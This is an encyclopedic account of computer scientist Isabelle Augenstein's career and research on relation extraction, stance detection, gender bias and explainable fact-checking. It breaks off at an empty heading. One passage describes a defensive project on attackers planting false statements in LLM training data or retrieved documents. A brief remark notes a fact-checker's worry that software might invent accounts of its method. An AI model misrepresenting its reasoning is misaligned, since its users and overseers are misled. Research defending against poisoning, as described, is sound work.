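# Isabelle Augenstein: career, research group and public roles

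## Studies in Heidelberg and Sheffield and a postdoc in London, 2008 to 2017

Isabelle Augenstein is a computer scientist and a full professor at the University of Copenhagen. She works on natural language processing (NLP), the field that covers computer methods for analysing and producing human language. Much of her work is on automated fact-checking, which uses software to find claims worth checking, gather evidence and predict whether the claims are true. She also studies how to explain what language models do.

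According to her *Curriculum Vitae*, Augenstein studied computational linguistics and psychology in Heidelberg from 2008 to 2011, began a doctorate at the University of Sheffield in October 2012, and was a postdoc at University College London (UCL) from March 2016 to June 2017. She moved to Copenhagen as an assistant professor in July 2017 and became an associate professor in February 2020 and a full professor in October 2022.

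Augenstein's early work centred on relation extraction, which means finding in text how two named things are related, such as an album and its artist. The output is a set of triples of subject, relation and object, for example (The Beatles, album, *Let It Be*). A knowledge base stores these triples. Search engines use knowledge bases to answer common questions without searching billions of pages each time. But filling one by hand is slow and expensive, and even the largest had big gaps at the time.

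Augenstein had first worked on the problem as an undergraduate. In her bachelor's thesis, *LODifier* (2011), supervised by Sebastian Padó in Heidelberg and Sebastian Rudolph in Karlsruhe, she set out to turn ordinary sentences into RDF, a standard format for triples. She and both supervisors then wrote a conference paper, *LODifier* (2012). The program picked out names, analysed the meaning of each sentence, worked out which sense of a word was meant, and wrote the result as linked data, meaning triples that point to entries in other public databases. LODifier linked to DBpedia, a knowledge base drawn from Wikipedia, and WordNet, a database of English words and their senses. Augenstein later judged it too fragile for the open Web because it depended on language tools that other groups had trained on newspaper text.

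### Distant supervision at Sheffield

Fabio Ciravegna and Diana Maynard supervised Augenstein's doctorate on extracting relations from the Web. She was attached to their department's LODIE project (Linked Open Data for Information Extraction), which a British research council funded. Ciravegna, Gentile and Zhang (2012) had presented the project in a workshop paper, *LODIE*. Augenstein's thesis, *Web Relation Extraction with Distant Supervision* (2016), draws mostly on papers she published during the doctorate.

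A relation extractor is usually a classifier. It takes a sentence and two names in it and decides which relation, if any, the sentence expresses. Training one in the ordinary way takes many sentences that people have labelled by hand, and a classifier trained on one kind of text tends to do worse on another. Distant supervision avoids the hand labelling by matching text against facts already in a knowledge base. Mintz and colleagues had given the method its standard form in 2009. In Augenstein's version it went like this:

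1. Take a knowledge base that already holds some facts of the wanted kind. She used Freebase, a large public one.
2. Collect text about the same subjects. She sent a search engine queries made up of the subject, its class and the relation, such as "The Beatles", "Musical Artist" and "Origin".
3. Label every sentence that names both the subject and the object of a known fact as a positive example of that relation. Label sentences that name the subject and something unrelated to it as negative examples.
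4. Train a classifier on these labels and run it on sentences about subjects whose entries are incomplete.

The third step introduces errors. Suppose Freebase records that *Let It Be* is an album by the Beatles. A Web page that says "Let It Be is the twelfth and final album by The Beatles" contains both names and expresses this fact, so the automatic label is correct. But the Beatles also released a single called "Let It Be". Because the names match, the method labels a sentence about the band and the single as an example of the album relation, and the classifier learns from the wrong context. Freebase also lists the song as a track, so the same confusion corrupts the examples for the track relation.

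In *Distantly supervised Web relation extraction for knowledge base population*, Augenstein, Maynard and Ciravegna (2016) tried to remove such examples before training, which they called seed selection. They used three filters that needed only Freebase and a word list. One dropped a name if it stood for two different things connected to the same subject, which removes *Let It Be* for the Beatles altogether. Another dropped names that were also among 571 very common English words. The last counted how many different things in Freebase shared a name and dropped the name if the count was above the upper quartile for its relation.

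They also loosened the rule that a sentence must name both parties. Writers name a band once and then call it "the band" or "they", so a system that requires the full name misses most of the information in a paragraph. The new rule accepted any sentence in a paragraph if another sentence there named the subject. The simplest variant used synonyms of the subject's class, taken from Wikipedia and WordNet, to decide whether "the band" meant the Beatles. It worked about as well as a trained tool from Stanford University.

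The test material was large for a doctoral project, at about a million pages from 76,000 websites. It covered musical artists, politicians, businesses, schools and universities, films, books and rivers, with 1,800 to 2,200 entries in each class. The system was trained on half of the known facts and tested on the other half. Precision is the share of extracted facts that were correct, and recall is the share of the test facts in Freebase that the system found.

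| Setting | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| No filters, one sentence at a time | 0.770 | 0.0401 |
| With the three filters | 0.801 | 0.0243 |
| Across sentences, no filters | 0.835 | 0.0492 |
| Across sentences, with the three filters | 0.857 | 0.0289 |

Recall was very low, partly because most of the facts in Freebase did not appear in the collected pages. Augenstein and her supervisors estimated that even a perfect extractor would have reached a recall of only 0.0917. The most precise setting found a little under a third of the facts the pages contained.

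The table shows that reading across sentences helped more than the filters did. The filters raised precision by three points but lowered recall by about two fifths, and a stricter cut-off made precision worse because the classifier performed better with noisy examples than with too few. Reading across sentences improved both precision and recall. Augenstein and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, because although each extra mention is harder to interpret, the system pools its guesses about a fact from many pages, and more guesses make the pooled answer more reliable. Precision also depended heavily on the pooling method. Merging all the evidence for a fact before classification gave a precision of 0.742, while classifying each mention separately and then combining the answers, with a cap on the number of answers per relation, gave 0.857.

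The remaining mistakes were simple ones. From a sentence that called *The Hunt for Red October* "a masterpiece of military fiction", the system extracted the genre as "fiction" rather than "military fiction". It also identified R. L. Stine, the children's horror writer, as the author of *Anna Karenina* because one of his books mentions the novel. Precision ranged from 0.744 for musical artists to 0.928 for schools and universities. Augenstein put the standard for adding facts to a knowledge base at about 0.9, so the method was accurate enough for only some classes.

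### Learning names and relations together

A relation extractor can only use names that an earlier program has identified. The usual programs were trained on newspaper text and recognised people, places and organisations. They put albums, songs and fictional characters in a leftover category, and the standard Stanford tool found only 43% of those in a sample of Augenstein's Web pages. A separate study in the thesis compared such tools across several kinds of text and found that they failed mainly on names absent from their training data. Because new names keep appearing, a larger training set would help only temporarily.

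Augenstein, Vlachos and Maynard (2015), in *Extracting Relations between Non-Standard Entities using Distant Supervision and Imitation Learning*, did not use the ready-made tool. They first applied crude rules to collect possible names, such as capitalised phrases and, for albums and similar entities, also links, list items, headings and text in bold or italics. These rules caught 85% of the leftover category but also collected a lot of text that wasn't names. One classifier then checked whether each candidate was the right type of thing, and a second checked whether the relation held.

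A sentence from the paper shows why two stages are needed. In it, "director Steven Spielberg" names Alfred Hitchcock, the maker of *Psycho*, as a hero. Both men are directors, but a single classifier that weighs all the clues at once tends to pick Spielberg as the director of *Psycho* because the word "director" is right beside his name. With two stages, both men pass the type check, and the second classifier uses the grammar that connects each man to the film to choose between them.

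Distant supervision provides no proper labels for the first stage. When Freebase does not confirm a pair, nobody knows whether the candidate was the wrong type of thing or the right type in the wrong relation. Imitation learning, a family of methods for training a sequence of decisions by their final outcome, avoids this problem. For each training sentence, the algorithm tries both answers at the first stage, runs the second stage if the first answer was "right type", and compares the outcomes with the label from Freebase. The first answer that led to the better outcome becomes the training target. The second stage trains only on the candidates that reach it. The whole procedure was repeated 12 times in these experiments so that the two classifiers could adjust to each other. Vlachos and Clark had tried the idea in 2014 on two relations about architecture. The new paper extended it to 18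 relations and compared it with ready-made name recognisers.

The joint method reached 0.588 on average precision, which scores a system over all its possible trade-offs between precision and recall. A single classifier with the same clues reached 0.552, a system with a fine-grained name recogniser called FIGER 0.483, and one with the Stanford tool 0.398. The joint method's gain over the single classifier was largest for some of the awkward relations, such as albums (0.569 against 0.409) and record labels (0.926 against 0.758). But it scored lower on politicians' birthplaces (0.548 against 0.709), probably because places are easy to recognise and a separate stage for them adds little.

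The paper only briefly mentions a second qualification. When only the top-ranked answer counts, the single classifier had the better F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), 0.356 to 0.329, and led on 16 of the 18 relations. The joint method gave fewer but slightly more reliable answers. That is a reasonable trade-off for filling a knowledge base, but a narrower result than readers might infer from the headline figure.

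Augenstein submitted her thesis in December 2015 and defended it in March 2016, the same month she started her postdoc in London. Sheffield awarded the degree in September.

### Stance detection

Augenstein began a second line of work in April 2015, when Kalina Bontcheva took her on as a part-time researcher in PHEME, a European project on judging the truth of rumours on social media. It was her main job from October 2015 to February 2016. The project led her to stance detection, the task of deciding whether a text is for, against or neutral towards a given target or claim. Stance can help in judging rumours because readers often react differently to true and false reports. Mendoza and colleagues had found in 2010 that 90% of the tweets responding to true reports affirmed them, while false reports drew mostly questions and denials.

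In *Stance Detection with Bidirectional Conditional Encoding* (2016), Augenstein, Rocktäschel and colleagues worked on a hard version of the task, in which the system is trained without labelled examples for the target and the tweet may not mention it. Their example, "@realDonaldTrump is the only honest voice of the @GOP", supports Donald Trump and also counts as opposing Hillary Clinton, whom it never names. A system that uses only the tweet therefore cannot give the right answer for both targets.

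Their solution used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), then a common choice for text. An LSTM reads one word at a time and carries forward a memory, *c*, and an output, *h*. The obvious design has one network read the target and another read the tweet, and joins the two results at the end. In conditional encoding the first network's final memory becomes the starting memory of the second. For the two-word target "Donald Trump" the computation runs:

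```
(h1, c1) = LSTM_target("Donald", 0, 0)
(h2, c2) = LSTM_target("Trump", h1, c1)
(h3, c3) = LSTM_tweet(first word of tweet, 0, c2)
(h4, c4) = LSTM_tweet(second word of tweet, h3, c3)
...
```

The first network passes its memory of the target, c2, to the second network, which uses it in processing every word of the tweet. The bidirectional version adds a second pair of networks that process the words from right to left, so that each word has context from both sides. A last layer uses the final outputs of both directions to classify the tweet as "favour", "against" or "none".

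The task came from SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in which organisers publish a dataset and teams submit systems. The training data were 5,628 labelled tweets about climate change, feminism, atheism, abortion and Hillary Clinton, and the test data were 707 tweets about Donald Trump. The score was the average of the F1 scores for "favour" and "against". Bidirectional conditional encoding scored 0.4901, the one-directional version 0.4734, and the design with two separate networks 0.4169. Always giving the most common answer scored 0.2972.

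One competition entry scored higher, at 0.5628, but its team had automatically labelled tweets about Trump, so Trump was no longer an unseen target. When Augenstein and colleagues did the same, using slogans such as "votetrump" and "#dumptrump" as clues, their model scored 0.5803, the best result on that dataset at the time.

On the Clinton tweets used for development, however, the bidirectional model scored 0.5515 when the tweet named her and 0.2660 when it did not. The two separate networks scored 0.2677 on the tweets that did not name her. Conditional encoding therefore helped a system interpret tweets that mentioned the target, but made no measurable difference for tweets that did not, like the Trump and Clinton example that had motivated the work. Augenstein and her colleagues left that problem to future research. They presented the paper in Austin, Texas, in November 2016, and she later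 included it among her contributions to fact-checking in her Copenhagen thesis, *Towards Explainable Fact Checking* (2021).

She returned to rumours in 2017. Derczynski, Bontcheva and colleagues ran RumourEval, a competition using data from PHEME (*SemEval-2017 Task 8*, 2017). Teams had to classify the tweets in a conversation about a rumour as supporting, denying, querying or commenting. *Turing at SemEval-2017 Task 8* (Kochkina, Liakata and Augenstein, 2017) describes the winning entry. Liakata was also one of the organisers, who kept the test data from all participants. Most other teams classified each tweet by itself. The winners split conversations into branches, running from the first tweet to a final reply, and used an LSTM to process each branch in order, so that its label for a reply depended on the earlier tweets.

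Their accuracy was 0.784, the best of eight teams. The runner-up scored 0.780, a difference of about four tweets in a test set of 1,049, and labelling every tweet as a comment would have scored 0.741. More seriously, the system recognised none of the 71 denying tweets, including the sarcastic "six years ago... real good evidence. Not!", and labelled 68 of them as comments. Denials were only 8% of the data, and Kochkina and colleagues had tuned the system for accuracy, the competition's measure, which falls little when a system fails on a rare class. Yet denials are what make stance useful for spotting false rumours. In the companion task of predicting whether a rumour was true, no team beat the baseline of always giving the most common answer.

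### Scientific papers and the London postdoc

In London, Augenstein worked with Sebastian Riedel in UCL's Machine Reading Group on a project to build knowledge bases of methods and algorithms from research papers, funded by the scientific publisher Elsevier. The project's main public product was a SemEval competition called ScienceIE. In *SemEval 2017 Task 10*, Augenstein, Das and colleagues (2017) published 500 paragraphs from papers in computer science, materials science and physics. Teams had to find the key phrases, sort them into tasks, processes and materials, and say which were synonyms or subtypes of one another.

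The organisers first hoped to choose the paragraphs by a method close to distant supervision, but key phrases were too hard to detect automatically and too few relations appeared in more than one paper. Instead, they chose the paragraphs partly by hand and paid students about £10 an hour to annotate them. Five of the 13 students did not finish. An expert annotated everything a second time and settled the disagreements.

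Twenty-six teams took part, and the best system for the whole task reached an F1 of 0.43. When the organisers supplied the boundaries of the key phrases, the best score for the remaining steps was 0.64. Much of the difficulty was in finding the key phrases, as it was with album titles in the thesis. In the training data, 22% of the key phrases were five words or longer, and 31% of the distinct phrases occurred only once.

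## The move to Copenhagen, the CopeNLU group and its grants

Augenstein left London in July 2017 for a tenure-track post at the University of Copenhagen's Department of Computer Science (DIKU). Tenure track is a probationary period that leads to a permanent job if an assistant professor does well enough. She got a permanent job on 1 February 2020 as an associate professor in the department's machine learning section.

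In a 2020 University of Copenhagen interview about her promotion, *Newly appointed Associate Professor will use machine learning to explain gender bias*, Augenstein said the most important change was that she could now formally supervise PhD students, her favourite part of the job. She explained that machine learning research is largely experimental, so somebody has to build the models and run many experiments on them. She said she and her colleagues could not write their papers without PhD students and postdocs, and she already had eight.

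The group began with one postdoc, Johannes Bjerva, who joined in the same month as Augenstein. The department funded his early work on methods that need little training data. At first Augenstein only co-supervised PhD students, including Mareike Hartmann, who worked on disinformation. According to Augenstein's CV, her first PhD student as main supervisor was Pepa Atanasova, who started in March 2019. Nils Rethmeier, Andreas Nugaard Holm and Dustin Wright followed by October. Atanasova and Wright both worked on fact-checking, she on explanations and he on scientific claims. Each had a partial fellowship of DKK 940,000 from the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie programme.

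The group took the name CopeNLU, short for Copenhagen Natural Language Understanding. Atanasova defended her thesis in November 2022, won two European dissertation prizes for it and stayed on as a postdoc. She became a tenure-track assistant professor in the department in September 2024. The CopeNLU home page listed Augenstein as the group's only leader in April 2024, but by December it listed both women as leaders. The group is affiliated with the Pioneer Centre for Artificial Intelligence, and its address is now the Østervold Observatory in Copenhagen.

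In June 2026 CopeNLU had five postdocs, seven PhD students and three visiting students besides its two leaders. Augenstein also co-supervised PhD students at other universities, including Cambridge and LMU Munich. Many former members have stayed in research. Bjerva is a full professor at Aalborg University's Copenhagen campus, where Wright is an assistant professor, and Miryam de Lhoneux, a former postdoc, is an assistant professor at KU Leuven in Belgium. Others went to companies. Erik Arakelyan, who defended his PhD in April 2025, does machine learning research at the chip maker NVIDIA, and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, a former postdoc, works on policy at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

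CopeNLU's research themes still include filling knowledge bases, processing scientific papers, and detecting stance, which were the subjects of Augenstein's earlier career. The other themes are fact-checking (which the group lists together with stance), explainable machine learning, question answering, learning from few labelled examples, social bias, and work across languages and cultures. Since 2024, the group has expanded its theme on gendered language to include racial bias and its multilingual theme to include cultures.

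### The main grants

Augenstein's first Danish grant for fact-checking, in 2017, was worth DKK 50,000. The six grants below total about DKK 38.4 million. DFF is Independent Research Fund Denmark, a public funder, and Sapere Aude is its scheme for research leaders. The European Research Council (ERC) gives Starting Grants to researchers who are building an independent team.

| Funder and scheme | Years | DKK million | Acceptance rate | Purpose |
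|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFF Project 1 | 2020–2023 | 2.9 | 16% | Detecting gender-biased language on social media |
| DFF Sapere Aude | 2021–2025 | 7.95 | 10% | Explaining attitudes on social media (EXPANSE) |
| Villum Synergy | 2021–2026 | 2.9 | 21.8% | Understanding the effects of trading algorithms that use NLP |
| ERC Starting Grant | 2023–2028 | 11.2 | 16% | Explainable and robust automatic fact-checking (ExplainYourself) |
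| DFF thematic call on AI | 2026–2030 | 7.2 | 6% | Human-centred explainable retrieval-augmented LLMs |
| DFF Project 2 | 2026–2030 | 6.3 | 7% | Making LLMs less susceptible to learning false information |

Most of this money pays for researchers. The Sapere Aude grant supported Kaffee, Arakelyan and a current PhD student, Arnav Arora, and the Villum grant funded Atanasova's postdoc. ExplainYourself supports four of the seven current PhD students and two of the five postdocs, so about half of the group depends on a grant that ends in September 2028.

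CopeNLU's 2024 home page lists Sapere Aude as current funding, but that grant ended in March 2025. The department's project list, on the University of Copenhagen's *Natural Language Understanding* page, gives 2024 as the last year of the gender-bias project, while the CV gives December 2023.

Both of the newest projects began in September 2026 and concern large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots. One is about retrieval-augmented LLMs, which search a collection of documents and then generate an answer from the question and the retrieved passages. The answer may also draw on what the model learned in training, and the user cannot easily tell which source it came from. Augenstein leads the project with Irina Shklovski, with whom she has studied the needs of professional fact-checkers. According to the job advertisement, *PhD and postdoc positions in Human-Centric Explainable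 NLU* (Augenstein, 2026), a postdoc will study what information people need when they use such systems, and a PhD student will work on steering the explanations that the systems give. The money comes from a call described in Independent Research Fund Denmark's *53 million DKK for research in artificial intelligence*, in which the selection committee noted a strong focus on explainability among the applications.

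Augenstein and Atanasova lead the other project, which treats false information as a security problem. An attacker might plant false statements in text that a developer later uses for training, or in documents that a finished model retrieves. According to CopeNLU's call for applicants, a postdoc will study what kinds of false information LLMs use at each stage of their life cycle, and a PhD student will work on limiting the damage from such attacks. The student will use mechanistic interpretability, which traces a model's output to the internal parts of the network that produced it. The group also plans to develop new ways to test how well the defences work.

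### From a grant to a result: gender bias

The gender-bias grant grew out of an unfunded study in which Augenstein and colleagues at Cambridge, University College London, Johns Hopkins University and Microsoft Research analysed 3.5 million books in their spare time. They found that writers tended to describe men by their behaviour and women by their looks. More than 75 news outlets covered the results in 2019.

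Augenstein planned to use the DFF money to move her research on bias from books to Twitter, from one language to several, and from men and women in general to named people such as politicians. She wanted to know whether bias was stronger in conservative countries, and whether it was associated with particular attitudes, for example towards parental leave or employment quotas.

The grant paid for the PhD of Karolina Stańczak, who started in June 2020. Her thesis, *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), won the science faculty's prize for best PhD thesis. One chapter is a study of the discussion site Reddit. The study's first author, Sara Marjanovic, had written her master's thesis on gender in politics under Augenstein and Stańczak.

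In *Quantifying gender biases towards politicians on Reddit*, Marjanovic, Stańczak and Augenstein (2022) studied what people write about politicians, whereas earlier studies had mostly used messages addressed to them. They collected English comments posted in 24 subreddits from July 2018 to December 2019. One program identified whom words like "she" referred to, and another matched each name to a list of about 317,000 politicians from Wikidata, a public knowledge base. This left 10.5 million comments mentioning 19,877 politicians, 3,742 of them women. About 71% of the comments came from a single subreddit, r/politics, and 89% were about politicians born in the United States.

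They then looked for five kinds of bias, starting with coverage, or how much attention men and women received. Redditors mentioned 6.5% of the women on the list and 6.2% of the men, and the number of comments per politician was distributed similarly for both. Women made up 18% of the list and, by the paper's own counts, received about 13% of all mentions (the text gives 16%, which does not fit those counts). Donald Trump alone accounted for 3.2 million mentions. Without him, women's share rises to about 17%, so the finding of roughly equal interest still holds.

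Marjanovic and colleagues compared the comments with 100,000 randomly shuffled versions of the data to see which politicians people mentioned together. Women appeared alongside other politicians of either sex more often than expected by chance. The researchers found little sign of the Smurfette principle, in which a lone woman stands at the edge of a group of men.

The clearest difference was in what people called them:

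| Name used | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Surname | 69.7% | 21.9% |
| Full name | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| First name | 2.1% | 25.1% |
| Other | 11.3% | 11.9% |

The odds of a commenter using the first name alone were about 15 times as high for a woman as for a man. That ratio is probably too large, because the method used the names recorded in Wikidata and so counted "Bernie", for Senator Bernard Sanders, as "other". But even if every "other" name for a man were a first name, the men's figure would be only about 13%, roughly half the women's. The reason for the gap is less clear. Marjanovic and colleagues suggest it reflects a lack of respect, but acknowledge that some women may prefer to go by their first names.

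They measured sentiment with a dictionary of more than 20,000 words, each scored from 0 to 1 for how positive it is and how much power it conveys. Comments about men averaged 0.325 for positivity and those about women 0.314. For power, the averages were 0.300 and 0.285. With millions of comments, even tiny gaps are statistically significant, and the researchers rightly called these differences negligible. A neural sentiment classifier gave a similar result.

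The last measure concerned the words people attached to each politician. A plain count would have made "Cherokee" a female word, because so many users discussed Senator Elizabeth Warren's claims of Cherokee ancestry. Marjanovic and colleagues therefore counted politicians instead of occurrences, using a form of pointwise mutual information:

```
PMI(w, g) = ln( e(w, g) × E / ( e(w) × e(g) ) )
```

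Here e(w, g) is the number of politicians of gender g described with the word w, e(w) is the number of either gender described with it, e(g) is the number of politicians of that gender, and E is the total number of politicians. A score of zero means the word is as common for that gender as expected. "Chairwoman" scored 1.42 for women and "pantsuit" 1.41, while the top male word, "bloke", scored only 0.17. The male scores are low because men made up 81% of the politicians, so even a word used only for men could not score above 0.21.

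Two volunteers sorted the 100 most skewed words for each gender. Of the female words, 19 were about the body, compared with 3 of the male words. Another 13 female words were about clothing or family, but no male words were. Work and political beliefs were the subject of 20 male words and 7 female words. Negative words were about equally common on both lists. These counts cover only the most skewed words, so they don't measure how much of the conversation about women concerned their bodies.

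The naming gap also varied with the subreddits' politics. The odds ratio for first names was 8.5 in left-leaning subreddits, 17.4 in right-leaning ones and 18.8 in r/the_Donald, a pro-Trump forum that Reddit later banned. Body-related words were more prominent among the words associated with women in r/the_Donald than in the left-leaning forums. But the forums may have discussed different politicians, and the study could not separate that effect from differences in how their users talk.

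Its most serious weakness is in the data processing. In a test on 100 hand-labelled comments, the name-matching program found the right woman only half the time. Marjanovic and colleagues estimate that they captured about 31% of the political conversation about women in these subreddits. The missing comments are unlikely to be a random sample, since the program probably performed worst on common first names. The researchers also did not match men and women by age or rank. They repeated the analysis without comments about Trump and found similar patterns.

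The study also covers only part of the original plan. Marjanovic and colleagues limited it to English because other languages had too few tools for resolving pronouns and matching names. Stańczak addressed the multilingual part in separate work on bias in language models.

In the University of Copenhagen's *Female politicians disadvantaged by online prejudices and stereotypes* (2022), Augenstein drew a broader conclusion from the group's research. She described a feedback loop in which stereotypes in books and comments shape language models and search engines, which then show the same stereotypes to users. When a voter clicks on a story about a politician's family, the system promotes more such stories. She argued that this can hurt women politically. Her account is plausible, but the Reddit study measured how people write about politicians and has no data on voting.

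### CheckStep

From September 2020 to February 2022, Augenstein also worked part-time at CheckStep, a content moderation start-up. She was a founding employee and its deputy head of research, though CheckStep called her head of research in a 2021 interview. Her academic work also dealt with harmful online content. In 2021 she won DKK 372,960 from DFF for a project on detecting online harms and explaining the decisions. A survey she co-wrote, published in 2023, compared what platforms need from harmful-content detection with what researchers were working on.

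## Research on automated fact-checking that explains its verdicts

An automated fact-checking system follows roughly the same steps as a professional fact-checker, and some systems then explain their verdicts. Augenstein's early fact-checking work in Copenhagen was mostly about predicting verdicts, but her later work, including the studies co-funded by her ERC project ExplainYourself, is mostly about explaining them.

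Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, used a claim about wind power that shows how the steps fit together:

1. Choose a claim. This one was that a windmill could turn until it fell apart and still not produce the energy that went into building it.
2. Retrieve evidence. There were two documents. One traced the claim to a misrepresented quotation. The original allowed that a badly placed windmill might never pay back its energy, but added that one on a good site could do so within three years. The other document reported no sign that making a turbine takes more energy than the turbine produces in its working life.
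3. Predict a verdict. An LLM called Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct judged the claim false, with a certainty of 31%.
4. Explain the verdict. The model pointed to the full quotation and to the comparison of energy over a turbine's lifetime.

The researchers took the claim and the documents from an existing dataset, DRUID, so the model carried out only the last two steps. The certainty figure reflects how clearly the model's internal scores favour one verdict over the other, not the probability that the verdict is right.

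### Predicting verdicts

A system that predicts verdicts needs many claims with known verdicts to learn from. In 2019 most public datasets of real claims were small, and the largest fact-checking dataset, FEVER, consisted of rewritten sentences from Wikipedia. For *MultiFC* (2019), Augenstein, Lioma and colleagues collected 34,918 real claims from 26 English-language fact-checking websites. They also entered each claim into Google and saved up to ten of the pages it returned as evidence.

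The websites' verdicts were difficult to compare because they had no common scale. The sites used 165 different labels in total, with between 2 and 27 on each site. Labels such as "misattributed", "not the whole story" and "grass roots movement!" are harder to compare across sites than "correct" and "incorrect". The researchers found 202 duplicate claims, of which 69 had different labels, usually with much the same meaning.

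Augenstein and colleagues had one model learn how the labels from different sites relate. Merging the labels by hand would have meant guessing what each site intended, and training a separate model for each site would have left some models with very few examples. Their model converts a claim and its evidence into a list of numbers, *h*, and each label into another list of the same length, *l*. It scores each label by the dot product *l · h* and chooses only among the labels used by the claim's site. Labels with similar meanings can end up with similar numbers, so a site with few claims benefits from what the model has learned on the others.

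The best version reached a macro F1 of 49.2%. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Adding the evidence pages and adding background details such as the speaker's name each improved the results. However, a model that uses background details might reach the right verdict because of who made the claim, without good evidence about the claim itself, and readers could not tell this from the verdict alone.

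### Explaining verdicts

Atanasova, Simonsen, Lioma and Augenstein presented *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (2020) as the first study on generating explanations for verdicts. They used LIAR-PLUS, a dataset of 12,836 statements from the American website PolitiFact, whose journalists write a long commentary on each ruling and often a short summary. The system learned to select sentences from the commentary that could serve as the summary.

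The researchers compared two models. One learned only to imitate the journalists' summaries, while the other also learned to predict the verdict. Human judges found that the jointly trained model's explanations covered the important points better and were better overall. Those explanations were also more effective at conveying the correct verdict. But the method is limited in practice because it needs an article that a fact-checker has already written, as Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) later pointed out in *Show Me the Work*, and no such article exists yet for a new claim.

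The 2020 paper is also the last of the ten papers in *Towards Explainable Fact Checking*, the thesis for which Augenstein received her *Doctor Scientiarum* (dr.scient.) in December 2021. The degree is a Danish higher doctorate, equivalent to the Habilitation in Germany and France. Candidates can submit a collection of published papers, as she did.

Augenstein argued in the thesis that fact-checking had come to depend on deep neural networks, whose inner workings are hard to explain, and that this was a problem if people were to base decisions on their output. EU law had also begun to require explanations, but fact-checking still had few methods for producing them and few datasets large enough to train such systems well. Much of the thesis therefore concerns learning from limited data, and she described its explanation methods as only a start. She wanted later research to study how explanations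 could support human decisions.

Jingyi Sun, a PhD student on ExplainYourself, sets out three standard criteria for explanations in her thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). An explanation is faithful if it reflects the computation behind the output, plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, and useful if it helps them do what they are trying to do. Sun notes that an explanation can be persuasive without being faithful, and may then give users unjustified confidence. The 2020 study asked people which explanation they preferred, which cannot show whether a persuasive explanation is faithful.

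CopeNLU researchers and outside colleagues proposed ways to detect unfaithful explanations in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), with Atanasova as first author. One test inserts a word into the claim. Suppose adding "rusty" before "windmill" in the claim above changes the verdict from false to true. Since nothing else has changed, the word must have influenced the model. If the new explanation discusses quotations and lifetime energy but never mentions rust, it omits a cause of the verdict and is unfaithful in that respect. An explanation that passes the test may still leave out other influences that nobody tested.

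### What fact-checkers want explained

For *Show Me the Work*, Warren and colleagues interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents in June and July 2024. Each interview lasted about an hour, and the researchers asked the participants to go through a claim they had recently checked.

The fact-checkers' need for explanations varied by step. Most did not much care how a tool picked out claims, because a poor suggestion did little harm. For evidence, they wanted to know why the tool considered a document relevant and which part of it mattered. They also insisted on primary sources such as court records, official statistics and original footage, while automated systems tend to use news articles, Wikipedia and other people's fact-checks. For verdicts, they wanted the tool to point to specific passages they could check themselves.

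Eight of the ten talked about uncertainty. Several did not know how to interpret a confidence score, and one asked what the difference between 65 and 74 meant. Another said that a bare percentage would make him more sceptical and that he would welcome a reason, for example that the tool had relied on a report by a scientist with a record of retracted papers.

All ten described giving their own readers the sources and tools they had used, so that readers could repeat the check. They wanted something similar from software, but disagreed about whether its explanations had to be faithful to its inner workings. Three would have accepted an easy explanation that was not faithful, if it helped them explain the result to readers. An American journalist worried that the software might invent an account of its method.

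Ten interviews in English cannot represent the whole profession, although the last two brought up no new themes. They also record what fact-checkers believe would help them, which may differ from what actually helps. Explanations did not always help in the earlier experiments that Warren and colleagues reviewed. In one, highlighting influential words or showing similar examples did not change what people believed about a news story, but made them more likely to follow the system when it was wrong. In another, written explanations helped laypeople identify false information but did not help journalists.

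### Explaining uncertainty

In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), Sun, Warren and colleagues tried to supply the reasons that the fact-checkers had found missing. They presented the work in July 2026 at ACL, a leading NLP conference. Their method, CLUE, looks for agreements and conflicts between the claim and the pieces of evidence, and then has the model explain how these affect its certainty.

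It starts by measuring the uncertainty. The model assigns a probability *P* to each of three answers: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. The uncertainty *u* for an input *X* is the entropy of these probabilities:

```
u(X) = − Σ P(y | X) × log P(y | X)
```

The sum runs over the three answers *y*. It is zero when the model puts all the probability on one answer and highest when it gives each answer a third.

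CLUE then examines the attention head in the model's final layer that matters most for the answer. An attention head is a component that weighs how strongly each word bears on every other word. Strong links between words in different texts yield pairs of phrases, and a second model, GPT-4o, labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. The first model then receives the three most important pairs and writes the explanation. A variant called steering also weakens the first model's attention to all other words as it writes.

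Sun and colleagues tested three models of 9 to 14 billion parameters on 600 claims from each of two datasets, DRUID and the health dataset HealthVer. They compared CLUE with a plain prompt that asked the model to point out conflicts and agreements itself. To measure faithfulness, they adapted the inserted-word test to check whether explanations were more likely to mention an inserted word when it had changed the model's uncertainty a lot. The score is a correlation between −1 and 1, and higher scores mean more faithful explanations.

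| Method | Lowest of six results | Highest of six results |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | −0.130 | −0.028 |
| CLUE | 0.005 | 0.089 |
| CLUE with steering | 0.020 | 0.102 |

With the plain prompt, the explanations were slightly less likely to mention the words that mattered. CLUE improved on this, reversing this tendency in every combination of model and dataset. But even a correlation of 0.102 is weak, so these explanations are still a poor guide to what drives the model's uncertainty.

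The human evaluation is less convincing than it first appears. Twelve people ranked explanations of 40 claims from the plain prompt, CLUE and CLUE with steering. Because two of the three explanations came from CLUE, random ranking would have put one of them first 67% of the time. The raters did so 73% of the time for helpfulness, 76% for avoiding redundancy and 68% for overall quality, the last of which is practically the same as chance. Sun and colleagues treat these results as a clear preference, and they also report that each CLUE variant ranked above the plain prompt. Agreement among the raters was only low to moderate.

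For the windmill claim, CLUE's uncertainty explanation correctly listed a headline as evidence against the claim. The headline denied that a professor had said windmills never repay their energy. The next point in the explanation listed the words "never generate" from the same headline as evidence for the claim. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that CLUE sometimes extracts fragments and mislabels them. Such an explanation could still be faithful if the fragment really did affect the model, but it would be hard for a reader to understand.

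### Testing explanations on users

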